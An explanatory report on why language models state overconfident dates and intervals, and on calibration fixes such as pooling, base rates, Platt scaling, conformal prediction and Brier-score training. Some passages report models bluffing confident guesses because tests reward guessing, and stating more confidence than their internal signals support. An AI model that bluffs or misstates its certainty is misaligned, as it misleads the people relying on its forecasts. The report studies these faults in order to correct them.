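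Developers and researchers usually put the current date in the prompt. The prompt in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) included the current date, the deadline and the number of days between them, so the model didn't have to do the subtraction.

Stating the date may not be enough, however. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked it for the current year, and they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", to see whether "was" or "will be" was more likely to come next. The model's implied current year was the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely than past ones. In 13 models without post-training, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

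Putting a different year in the system prompt changed the answer to a direct question about the current year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by the verbs only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with shifted years also mostly failed to move the implied year, which matched the target in one model out of eight. A model can therefore give the year as 2027 when asked, but still use verbs that place 2026 in the future.

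van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test forecasts, so the effect on predicted dates is a guess. A model might count the waiting time from the wrong year, or treat an event planned for 2026 as still to come. Both mistakes would make its dates too early, and the risk should be greatest when the training data ended long before the question.

In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, changing the date in the system prompt altered models' calibration as well as their accuracy. In a one-week test of GPT-5.1 in December 2025, accuracy on one set of questions varied by up to 4 percentage points from day to day. Asking a Llama model to reason step by step made it more sensitive to the date, because a different date could change the first few words of the reasoning and so everything after them. The changes followed no pattern over the year, so they would probably scatter a model's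 dates for the bridge instead of making them all too early or too late.

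## Why models give dates and ranges that are too exact

Giving a single date with no range and giving a range that is too narrow are different faults and may have different causes. Researchers have proposed several causes, which could all operate at once. Most of the evidence comes from quiz questions and series of numbers, so it applies to dates only by analogy.

### One answer drawn from many

The software draws only one of the replies a model could give. Even if the distribution of those replies exactly matched the correct distribution of dates for the bridge, each user would see a single date and would have to ask many times to see the uncertainty.

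This explains why a single reply doesn't show the alternatives, but not why the reply names a month. The software would produce "some time between 2027 and 2030" just as easily if training had made those words probable.

The explanation also assumes that token probabilities form a sensible forecast, but they often don't. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tests whether token probabilities match the odds that a prompt implies. In an example from *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (Kensho, 2025), a web article by the same team, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and takes one, and the model has to supply its colour. "Red" should get about 50.3% of the probability, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

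Details that should make no difference, such as the order of the colours in the prompt, had large effects. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all of its probability on purple, however many there were of each colour. When white came first, it chose the more numerous colour 99 times out of 100. None of the six models in the original test, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, gave probabilities closer to the correct ones than probabilities assigned at random.

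Kensho reran the test on newer models and found no clear improvement. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the one listed first. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when their reasoning is off, so the reruns don't show what these models do after reasoning.

If July is only slightly more likely than June or August, a model that favors the most likely answer may still answer "July" nearly every time. But choosing an answer is different from stating a probability. A model could complete a sentence about a marble's color with "red" every time and still say "about 50%" when asked for the chance of red.

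In another test, the model's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it stated in words. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer their estimation questions with a single whole number, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They built each range by adding numbers to it, most probable first, until their combined probability passed the stated level. These ranges contained the answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% at the 99% level, compared with 63% and 64% for the ranges stated in words. However, their interval score at the 90% level was worse, at 33.3 compared with 27.9 for the stated ranges.

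### Losing the tails

Epstein and colleagues have a theory of how the tails get lost, which they call the perception tunnel. They propose that the model has inferred a full distribution for the answer, but on each attempt treats one slice of it as the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, and its position varies at random between attempts.

In the bridge example, β is 65%, so the slice covers 65% of the distribution. On one attempt, the slice might run from the 10% quantile to the 75% quantile. The model then leaves out 5% of the slice on each side, and its "90% window" runs from late May 2027 to the start of August 2028. On another attempt, the slice might run from the 30% quantile to the 95% quantile, which gives a window from mid-September 2027 to January 2030. Neither is close to the correct window, which runs from April 2027 to September 2030.

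Wherever the slice falls, the window holds the same share of the full distribution. If that distribution is correct, then:

coverage = β × nominal level

With β at 65%, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, and it could not exceed 65% at any level. GPT-4o-mini showed similarly flat coverage, at about 60% for all three levels.

That flat coverage is the main evidence for the theory, but it fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that models ignore the requested confidence level and give the same range every time. Epstein and colleagues present the tunnel as an assumption, and the theory doesn't identify anything inside a model that would cut off the tails. It also assumes that the full distribution is in the right place, but in several of the tests described earlier, the models' estimates were consistently too high or too low.

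Pooling a model's answers could distinguish this theory from the simpler one. If the slices move about at random, then over many attempts the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends should approach the true 5% and 95% quantiles. If the model just repeats one narrow range, pooling its answers won't help.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues trace overconfident answers to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues add that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn".

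A test that asked for the month the bridge will reopen would work the same way. "July 2027" has an expected score of 0.06, while "I don't know" scores 0. The correct 90% window would also score 0 if the grader accepted only a month. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that wrong answers lose points. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the expected score for "July 2027" falls to −8.4.

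"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

A simple proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under this kind of grading. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the grading has made models overconfident, but they don't test this with an experiment. Developers do compete on these tests, but they also train models on much else. The argument is about whether a model answers or abstains, so it explains why a model gives a month with no range better than it explains why a model gives too narrow a range. Someone who asks for a 90% range has already allowed the model to be unsure.

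### Raters who mark down doubt

The human ratings that developers use in post-training can be a more direct cause of false precision. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model, the network that predicts their preferences, will score those answers higher, and the language model will learn to sound confident.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2. The models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. When prompted to say how certain they were, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. To find the source of this overconfidence, the researchers compared models at different stages of training and examined reward models and the human ratings behind them. They identified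 training on human feedback as a key contributor and found that the human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They added confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had originally rejected the answer. Language models also rated their own confidence near the top of the scale after preference training, whereas the same models had used a wider range of scores before it.

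The researchers then changed the reward to favour high confidence only for good answers, which produced better calibrated models than standard training did. This makes it much more likely that the reward causes the overconfidence. The models they trained had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and developers may already correct for the problem.

A high confidence score is different from a narrow range, and neither study asked raters to choose between "July 2027" and "2027 to 2030". But people do seem to prefer narrow ranges, as Yaniv and Foster found. If raters of chatbot answers do the same, post-training would teach models to give ranges that are too narrow.

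### Calibration before and after post-training

If post-training rewards confidence, a model should be better calibrated before post-training than after it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A to D were well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

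The same pattern appears in more recent open-weight models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with and without post-training. It measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the gap by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat widened it by another 2.7 points.

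The damage varied widely between models. The gap grew from 5.7 to 10.9 points overall for the larger Llama model, and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma model. Post-training therefore doesn't have to ruin calibration, and the result probably depends on what the developer rewards. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested on ages at death had extensive post-training but were still much better calibrated than ordinary chat models.

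### More trust in its own answers

The same study found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. The researchers showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of the four options as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They presented the same answer, word for word, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

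All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared in school mathematics and in open-ended questions.

Only one of the four options could be correct, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they came from the user, the average was between 135% and 243%. Favouring its own answers therefore explains only part of a model's overconfidence.

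Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since otherwise it would have given a different one. They didn't test this directly. If it holds for forecasts, the order of questions could matter. A model that has already written "July 2027" might give too narrow a range around that month when the user then asks for one. However, the study covered only questions with known answers, and the bias was sometimes tiny, such as 1.5 points for the larger Llama model when it stated a percentage.

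### Answers chosen before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to consider delays and widen their ranges. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reasoning changes a forecast. They gave Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting, questions with short answers, such as the name of a court or a stadium. The model answered each question ten times with its usual reasoning and ten times without it. To make it skip the reasoning, they inserted an empty block where the reasoning would go.

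The model's forced answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the 302 main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

Reasoning did narrow the choice. Before reasoning, the model spread its probability over several candidates. On about two-thirds of the questions, reasoning moved more of that probability to the leading candidate. This is a problem unless the leading candidate is usually right. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

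If a date forecast worked like this, the model would favour July 2027 from the start, and its written reasoning would mostly make July look more certain. A reader would see several paragraphs about contractors and weather and assume that the month came from them. In a related test with a smaller model, removing a news article often changed the forecast, and in 23% of the cases where the forecast clearly changed, the reasoning didn't change at all.

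Sarfati and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the smaller model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. They conclude that the model is overconfident more because it misreports how likely it is to be right than because it lacks that information. This conclusion may be too strong. The probe was trained on thousands of questions with known outcomes, which would correct for overconfidence, and it was no better than the stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

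The tests of forced answers all used one model, and none asked for a range. Reasoning may help more with other kinds of forecast, as it seems to have with the ages at death.

### Trends that stop

Some forecasts go wrong because the model extends a trend that later breaks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models can make worse forecasts on questions where a trend breaks. They tested about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines many standard tests. Each model gave five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

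Their first set of questions came from Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires. Computer players competed against each other, and the researchers stopped each game partway through to turn the position into a written report. The models then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury, population and number of cities at seven later points in the game. The games were new, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

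More capable models made better forecasts for the nearest point, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. They tended to do worse for the furthest point, where the correlation was −0.42. This reversal appeared for the four quantities that often fall, such as the treasury, which dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. It didn't appear for the number of technologies, which can't fall, or for the overall score.

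Many factors affect a game, so the next experiment isolated the shape of the trend. It used 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure slows the spread. The models were given 60 days of rising numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models again did worse. In a control, the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped, and more capable models did better. They also did better when the drop was permanent. A sudden fall therefore doesn't make more capable models do worse unless accelerating growth comes before it.

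| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Game worlds, furthest point | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 (not significant) |

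The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend in each had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail in this way. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe. The influenza result also supports the explanation, since influenza outbreaks overshoot much less than the worst measles outbreaks and the reversal disappeared in the influenza data.

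### Size and post-training in Llama

Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, with and without post-training at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model continued each of 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times by writing more numbers.

Larger model size and post-training both made the epidemic forecasts worse at 210 days. Post-training multiplied the error by more than ten on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The larger model's average CRPS after post-training was about 4 × 10¹⁶ infections a day, even excluding the most extreme series. The largest simulated population was one million people, though the models had no information about that limit. On the straight-line series, post-training never multiplied the error by ten at 210 days.

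This is some of the best evidence that post-training can damage a forecast's spread, because the compared models have the same origin. It can't show which part of post-training is responsible, since Meta's versions combine preference training with instruction tuning and other steps. Writing more numbers is also a different task from stating quantiles.

### Knowing about the break without using it

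A model that recognizes its data as coming from an epidemic should predict that the growth will end. When the prompt named the country and start date, the correlation between capability and performance on COVID-19 changed from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models did better with this context. Their tendency to do worse also disappeared for house prices and weakened for measles. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference.

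Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 attempts when asked directly about the economies in question, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, then added "But following the trend..." and gave medians about seven million times too high. A general reminder that the trend might not continue didn't improve forecasts of hyperinflation or COVID-19.

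### How wider ranges can score worse

These results seem to conflict with *QuantSightBench*, where newer models' intervals generally contained the truth more often. But the more capable models in Merrill and colleagues' tests gave wider ranges, mostly because the upper end was higher; the lower end hardly changed. The outcome fell below their 90% quantile more often, as it should.

Unlike coverage, the CRPS depends on how far the quantiles are from the outcome. Suppose two forecasters give 90% quantiles of 1,000 and 1,000,000 cases a day for an epidemic that fades to 500. Coverage treats the two forecasts the same because the outcome is below both quantiles, but the pinball loss is 50 for the first and 99,950 for the second. A few losses as large as the second can outweigh a general improvement in coverage.

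The usual error was an upper end that was too low, even among forecasts where huge overshoots worsened the average score. On average across the models, only 61% of outcomes in the game worlds fell below the 90% quantile, and for measles 16 weeks ahead only 21% did. Merrill and colleagues describe the fault as an upper tail that is too high, which is true of the series where growth stopped but not of most forecasts.

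Yes-or-no questions almost completely hide this problem. More capable models did better on such questions about the same games, because the Brier score is the same whether a model expects a threshold to be passed by a little or by a factor of a million.

The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and most of the tests on real data kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Full reasoning may not fix the problem, because in the game worlds the reversal was somewhat stronger among models that reasoned by default, though there were only 11 of them.

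### A date read off a trend

Merrill and colleagues asked for quantities on fixed dates. Many questions about dates reverse this problem by asking when a growing quantity will reach some level. A model that overestimates the growth will give a date that is too early.

Say a country has 1,000 electric lorries on 1 January 2027, and someone asks when it will have 64,000. That takes six doublings, because 2⁶ is 64, and the waiting time is:

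waiting time = number of doublings × time per doubling

If sales need to double six times from January 2027 to reach a target, and they double every six months, they will reach it in January 2030. A model that fits one growth rate to past figures could give that month without indicating any uncertainty. But a few years of sales may fit several rates almost equally well. Doubling every four months gives January 2029, and doubling every nine months gives July 2031. Even if the doubling time is certain to be between five and seven months, the date could be anywhere from July 2029 to July 2030.

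The range of possible dates widens as the target gets further away. For twelve doublings, the same range of four to nine months per doubling gives waits of 48 to 108 months, a spread of five years. The date also depends on the starting figure and on how the thing being counted is defined. If it is unclear whether vans count as lorries, and including them would double the starting figure, then counting them shortens the wait by one doubling.

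All of this assumes a steady growth rate. If the number doubles every four months at first, and every nine months after the third doubling, the wait is 39 months instead of 24. If buyers run out at 40,000 lorries, the number never reaches the target. A window that allows only for uncertainty about the value of a steady rate leaves out both possibilities, so it ends too early.

Forecasts for the bridge repair are less prone to this error, because repair progress doesn't grow by doubling. A model might extrapolate in a straight line and predict that a repair 40% complete after four months will take ten months in total. More capable models extrapolated straight lines well, but the control series don't show whether they would expect the last tenth of a repair to take as long as the first half.

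### What is shown and what is conjecture

Experiments have shown that a model's token probabilities can imply far more certainty than the odds it states, that some reward models score confident answers higher, and that post-training worsened calibration in several model families. They have also shown that models express more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own, and that more capable models overshoot more when an accelerating growth trend breaks. Experiments also found that forecasts are mostly settled before the reasoning, but this evidence comes from one specialised model.

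The perception tunnel and the claim that standard tests have made models overconfident are both conjectures. For date windows, all of these causes are still partly conjecture, because none of the experiments compared models' 90% windows with the dates when events happened. The evidence is strongest for post-training as a cause, since changing the reward reduced overconfidence. A good test would give the same date questions to a model before and after post-training and compare the windows.

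## How to get a better range from a model

A user can get a somewhat better range by asking the question differently. The more dependable corrections need a record of past forecasts or further training. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on quantities, quiz questions and yes-or-no forecasts, so how well they work for dates is partly a guess.

### Asking for dates with probabilities

The question "When will the bridge reopen?" lets the model choose what kind of answer to give. It is better to ask for the dates by which the bridge has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having reopened, and for the chance that it never will. If the chance of never reopening is 5%, the right dates are May 2027, January 2028 and August 2030. The request should say that the percentages are out of all outcomes, including never reopening. If they cover only the outcomes in which the bridge reopens, the last date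 becomes October 2029.

Stating a probability in the prompt can improve the range. *QuantSightBench* compared a prompt that asked for a 90% interval with one that left the level open. Stating the level raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68.2% to 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67.0% to 73.6%, and it improved both models' interval scores by about 35%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model given no level wasn't asked for 90% coverage, but without a level a reader can't tell how often the range should contain the true value. Even with the level stated, coverage was far below 90%, although the prompt called the model "a calibrated forecasting assistant" and told it to use wide intervals if it found no relevant articles.

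A user can also choose the dates and ask for the probabilities. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) did this for cancer patients, asking a model for the chance of survival at 21 points, every six months from 0 to 10 years. For the bridge, the user would ask for the chance that it is still closed at the end of each June and December. Together, the answers show the whole distribution, and the user can check that the probabilities never rise from one date to the next.

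The order of the questions may matter too, because models tend to trust answers they have already given. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o how confident they were about a question separately from asking for the answer, which significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of quiz questions. They didn't test ranges, but asking for the range before the single best date takes no extra effort.

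### More reasoning and web search

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, but the evidence on whether more reasoning improves ranges is mixed. In *QuantSightBench*, going from low to high reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 69.9% to 72.7%. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78.4%, and fell to 76.0% at high effort.

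When Hobor and colleagues combined all the reasoning models they tested, more reasoning effort made the ranges wider, but the ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often. Combining the models obscures some differences. GPT-5.2's typical error, for example, fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed. Some of the comparisons are also unreliable because the models skipped different questions at each level. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to answer 89% of the questions at low effort because it used up its token allowance before reaching an answer.

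Both studies suggest using at least medium reasoning effort, though neither suggests that effort alone will fix the ranges. More reasoning can help a model use what it knows about bridge repairs, but it can't give the model the information in the inspection report.

Web search might supply it, but here the studies conflict more directly. *QuantSightBench* reports that searching the news archive improved forecasts, most of all for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But GPT-5.1's coverage was lower with search (74.6%) than with only a short background note (between 76.0% and 78.4%), and Sonnet 4.5's coverage was also slightly lower with search.

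Hobor and colleagues gave four models web search on up to 25 questions from each of their four datasets, and the estimates got worse overall. Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, but on only 32 questions, so the improvement could be chance.

The type of question probably explains much of the conflict. Hobor and colleagues asked for statistics they had calculated from raw data, which no published source states directly. A search could find only related figures, which may have made good estimates worse. A question about a bridge is more like those in *QuantSightBench*, because newspapers and the city report on the repair. Search is therefore worth using for dates, especially when the event was announced after the model's training data ends. The user should still check that the pages are about the right bridge and that the model hasn't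 just built a narrow range around the city's official schedule.

### Asking several times, or several models

Combining the answers from several new conversations, or from several models, usually gives a wider range. The best way to combine them is to pool the distributions. The user averages the probabilities that the bridge will be open by each of a series of dates, then reads the new quantiles off the averages. Averaging the endpoints of the windows is simpler but loses much of the benefit.

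Suppose two models use a log standard deviation of 0.4 for the bridge instead of the correct 0.8. One has a median of 8 months and the other 18 months.

| Forecast | 90% window, in months after closure | Actual chance of containing the date |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 4.1 to 15.4 | 53% |
| Second model | 9.3 to 34.8 | 53% |
| Average of the ends | 6.7 to 25.1 | 59% |
| Pooled distributions | 4.8 to 30.1 | 75% |

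Pooling helps because the models disagree, but the window is still too narrow, because each model was overconfident to begin with.

In a Metaculus survey of 39 bot makers from its autumn 2025 forecasting tournament, 86% of the prize-winners combined several forecasts. Some bot makers add a model from another company because its mistakes are less likely to match those of the other models.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a model knows the date. Every run uses the same training and the same prompt, so ten runs are more like one witness questioned ten times than ten witnesses. If the model's error has one part that all runs share and another that varies between runs, then:

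variance of the average's error = shared variance + varying variance ÷ number of runs

Suppose the error shared by all runs has a standard deviation of 6 months and the error that varies between runs has one of 3 months. A single run is then typically off by 6.7 months, and the average of ten runs by 6.1. Adding more runs can't bring this below 6 months. But the answers differ by only about 3 months, so their spread makes the forecast look about twice as accurate as it is.

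Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because much of their training text is the same. If they all guess too low, as they mostly did on the American health survey described earlier, the pooled forecast will also be too low.

### Starting from how long similar events took

Past cases can correct errors that all the models share, because the evidence comes from outside the models. The user, or a model with search, first decides what counts as a similar event, such as a road bridge closed for structural repair in the same country, and then lists how long each closure lasted. The definition should be set before anyone looks at the durations, because people who have seen them may be tempted to leave out inconvenient cases.

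Suppose the user finds 19 such closures and sorts them from shortest to longest. The 2nd took 4 months, the 10th took 12 and the 18th took 36. The 19 lengths divide the range of possible lengths into 20 intervals, and if the new repair is like the others, its length is equally likely to fall in any of them. Two of the 20 intervals lie below the 2nd closure, so the repair has a 10% chance of taking no more than 4 months. It has a 50% chance of taking no more than 12 months and a 90% chance of taking no more than 36. The 10%, 50% and 90% dates are therefore May 2027, January 2028 and January 2030.

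The list should include bridges that are still closed, handled with the Kaplan–Meier method described earlier, because counting only finished repairs would make the forecast too early. If the new bridge has already been closed for eight months, only repairs that lasted longer than eight months are relevant. The user can then adjust the dates for anything unusual, such as a bankrupt contractor. A model asked to recall past cases from memory may invent some, so each case needs a source.

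The evidence for this method is encouraging but limited. In the Metaculus survey, 34% of the prize-winners said their bots looked up similar questions that had already been resolved, and none of the other respondents said this. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated rates from past cases rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. These are correlations from a small survey, and good bot makers may also do other things well. The bots also answered all kinds of forecasting questions, not just ones about dates.

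In the study by Renda and colleagues, estimates based on five records matched or beat o4-mini's in two subjects, so even a short list of real repairs could be more useful than a model's general estimate.

### Correcting yes-or-no forecasts

With a record of past forecasts and outcomes, a user can measure how overconfident a model is and adjust its new forecasts to match. For yes-or-no questions, a common method is Platt scaling. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. The correction is then:

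corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

A standard statistics program finds the values of a and b that best fit the past outcomes. If the model was overconfident, b is below 1 and the probabilities move towards 50%. If it tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", a is negative.

In an earlier example, a model gave the bridge a 96% chance of being open by the end of 2028, when the correct figure was 81%. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, Platt scaling turns 96% into 83% and leaves 50% unchanged. Because b is positive, applying the same correction to a series of deadlines keeps their probabilities in order.

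When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. The gain was small but statistically significant, and the method takes almost no work to apply. It can't correct a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are infinite. Many bot makers avoid this problem by limiting how extreme a forecast can be.

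### Correcting ranges

For ranges, the matching method is conformal prediction, which widens new windows according to how badly past ones missed. Epstein and colleagues used this version:

1. Collect the model's windows for past questions whose outcomes are known.
2. For each one, measure the miss, meaning how far the outcome fell outside the window. If it fell inside, the miss is negative and equals the distance to the nearer end.
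3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest.
4. For a 90% target, multiply the number of forecasts plus one by 0.9, and round up. This gives the position of the miss to use.
5. Move both ends of every new window outwards by that miss.

For a 90% range based on 19 past forecasts, each end of the window moves out by the 18th smallest miss, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that miss is four months, a window of March to September 2028 becomes November 2027 to January 2029. If the 18th smallest miss is negative, the windows were too wide and the method narrows them.

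The reasoning is the same as for the 19 past repairs. If the new forecast is like the old ones, its miss is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being larger than the 18th-smallest past miss. This holds for any distribution of misses, however poor the original windows were.

For waiting times, it makes sense to measure misses as ratios, since widening a window by a number of months could move its start to before the bridge closed. The model with the right median but half the correct log standard deviation gives a window of 6.2 to 23.2 months. If the 18th smallest miss is a factor of 1.93, the corrected window runs from 3.2 to 44.7 months, which is exactly right.

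In the test by Epstein and colleagues, the correction brought all three models' coverage close to the stated level. The 99% intervals had contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and after the correction they contained it about 99% of the time. Interval scores at that level improved by 54% for GPT-4o-mini and by 59% on average across the three models. At the 90% level, they improved by 25% on average.

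Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. They describe the widening as two to five times, but their formula adds that multiple of the width on each side of the estimate, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide. These ranges reflect the real uncertainty, but they may be too wide to be useful.

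A higher target requires more past forecasts. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, but a 95% target requires at least 19. With only 15, the rule would require the 16th smallest miss, which doesn't exist. The guarantee holds only on average across the sets of past forecasts a user might have collected. With 19 forecasts and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the corrected windows will contain the date less than 80% of the time in the long run.

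### When the correction fails

The guarantee depends on the new question being like the old ones. If a user measured the misses in quiet years and a steel shortage then delays every bridge, the new misses will be larger and the widened range will be too narrow. A new version of the model or a different prompt can also make the record of misses out of date.

Measuring how far a model's three-year windows miss takes either three years or a backtest, which risks leakage. A user can therefore correct windows of a few weeks or months much more reliably than a long window like the one for the bridge.

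Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over all questions, and the correction doesn't identify which forecasts are doubtful. Adding four months to both ends of every window would turn an exact eclipse date into an eight-month window, while the window for a difficult repair might still be far too narrow.

Widening each range in proportion to its original width works better, as long as the model gives wider ranges when it has less information, as the models in *QuantSightBench* did to some extent. Another remedy is to keep separate records for repairs, court rulings and product launches, but each record then needs enough forecasts of its own.

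### Training models to state honest probabilities

Developers can also change how the model forecasts in the first place. Ordinary training on problems with known answers, like most tests, rewards confident guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a Brier score from the usual one point for a correct answer:

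reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

Here q is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's actual probability.

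The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with the same model after ordinary training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on general-knowledge questions and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with almost no loss of accuracy. On subjects outside the first model's training, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

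In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events. They trained it on resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on 100,000 generated ones, then tested it on 1,265 later questions. The average of seven runs had a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.089 for the model before training and 0.093 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Market prices were better calibrated, with an error of 0.043.

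### How a good reward can still cause overconfidence

Early versions of Turtel and colleagues' model became extremely overconfident, even though the Brier score is proper. In training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the program reinforces those that score above the group's average. The overconfidence came from a standard step that divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

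Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model's answers are 85% and 95%. If the event happens, the 95% answer scores better by 0.02. If it doesn't, the 85% answer scores better by 0.18. The smaller difference comes up nine times as often, so over many questions the two cancel out and the model stays near 90%. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the two scores makes both differences the same size. Because the 95% answer scores better nine times out of ten, training then pushes the model towards 100%.

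With this division step, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. However, some answers contained gibberish when the step was removed. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in questions with several possible outcomes. Removing the division improved the probabilities and left accuracy about the same.

### From yes or no to open questions

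In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model, OpenForecaster, on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model has 8 billion parameters and was competitive with much larger models of the time. The training also improved its calibration on science and general-knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting.

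They found that a model trained with the reward used by Damani and colleagues answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a good guess on a hard question earned hardly any reward. An answer with a 6% chance of being right had an expected reward of 0.004. Adding an extra point for each correct answer raised that to 0.064, and "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers.

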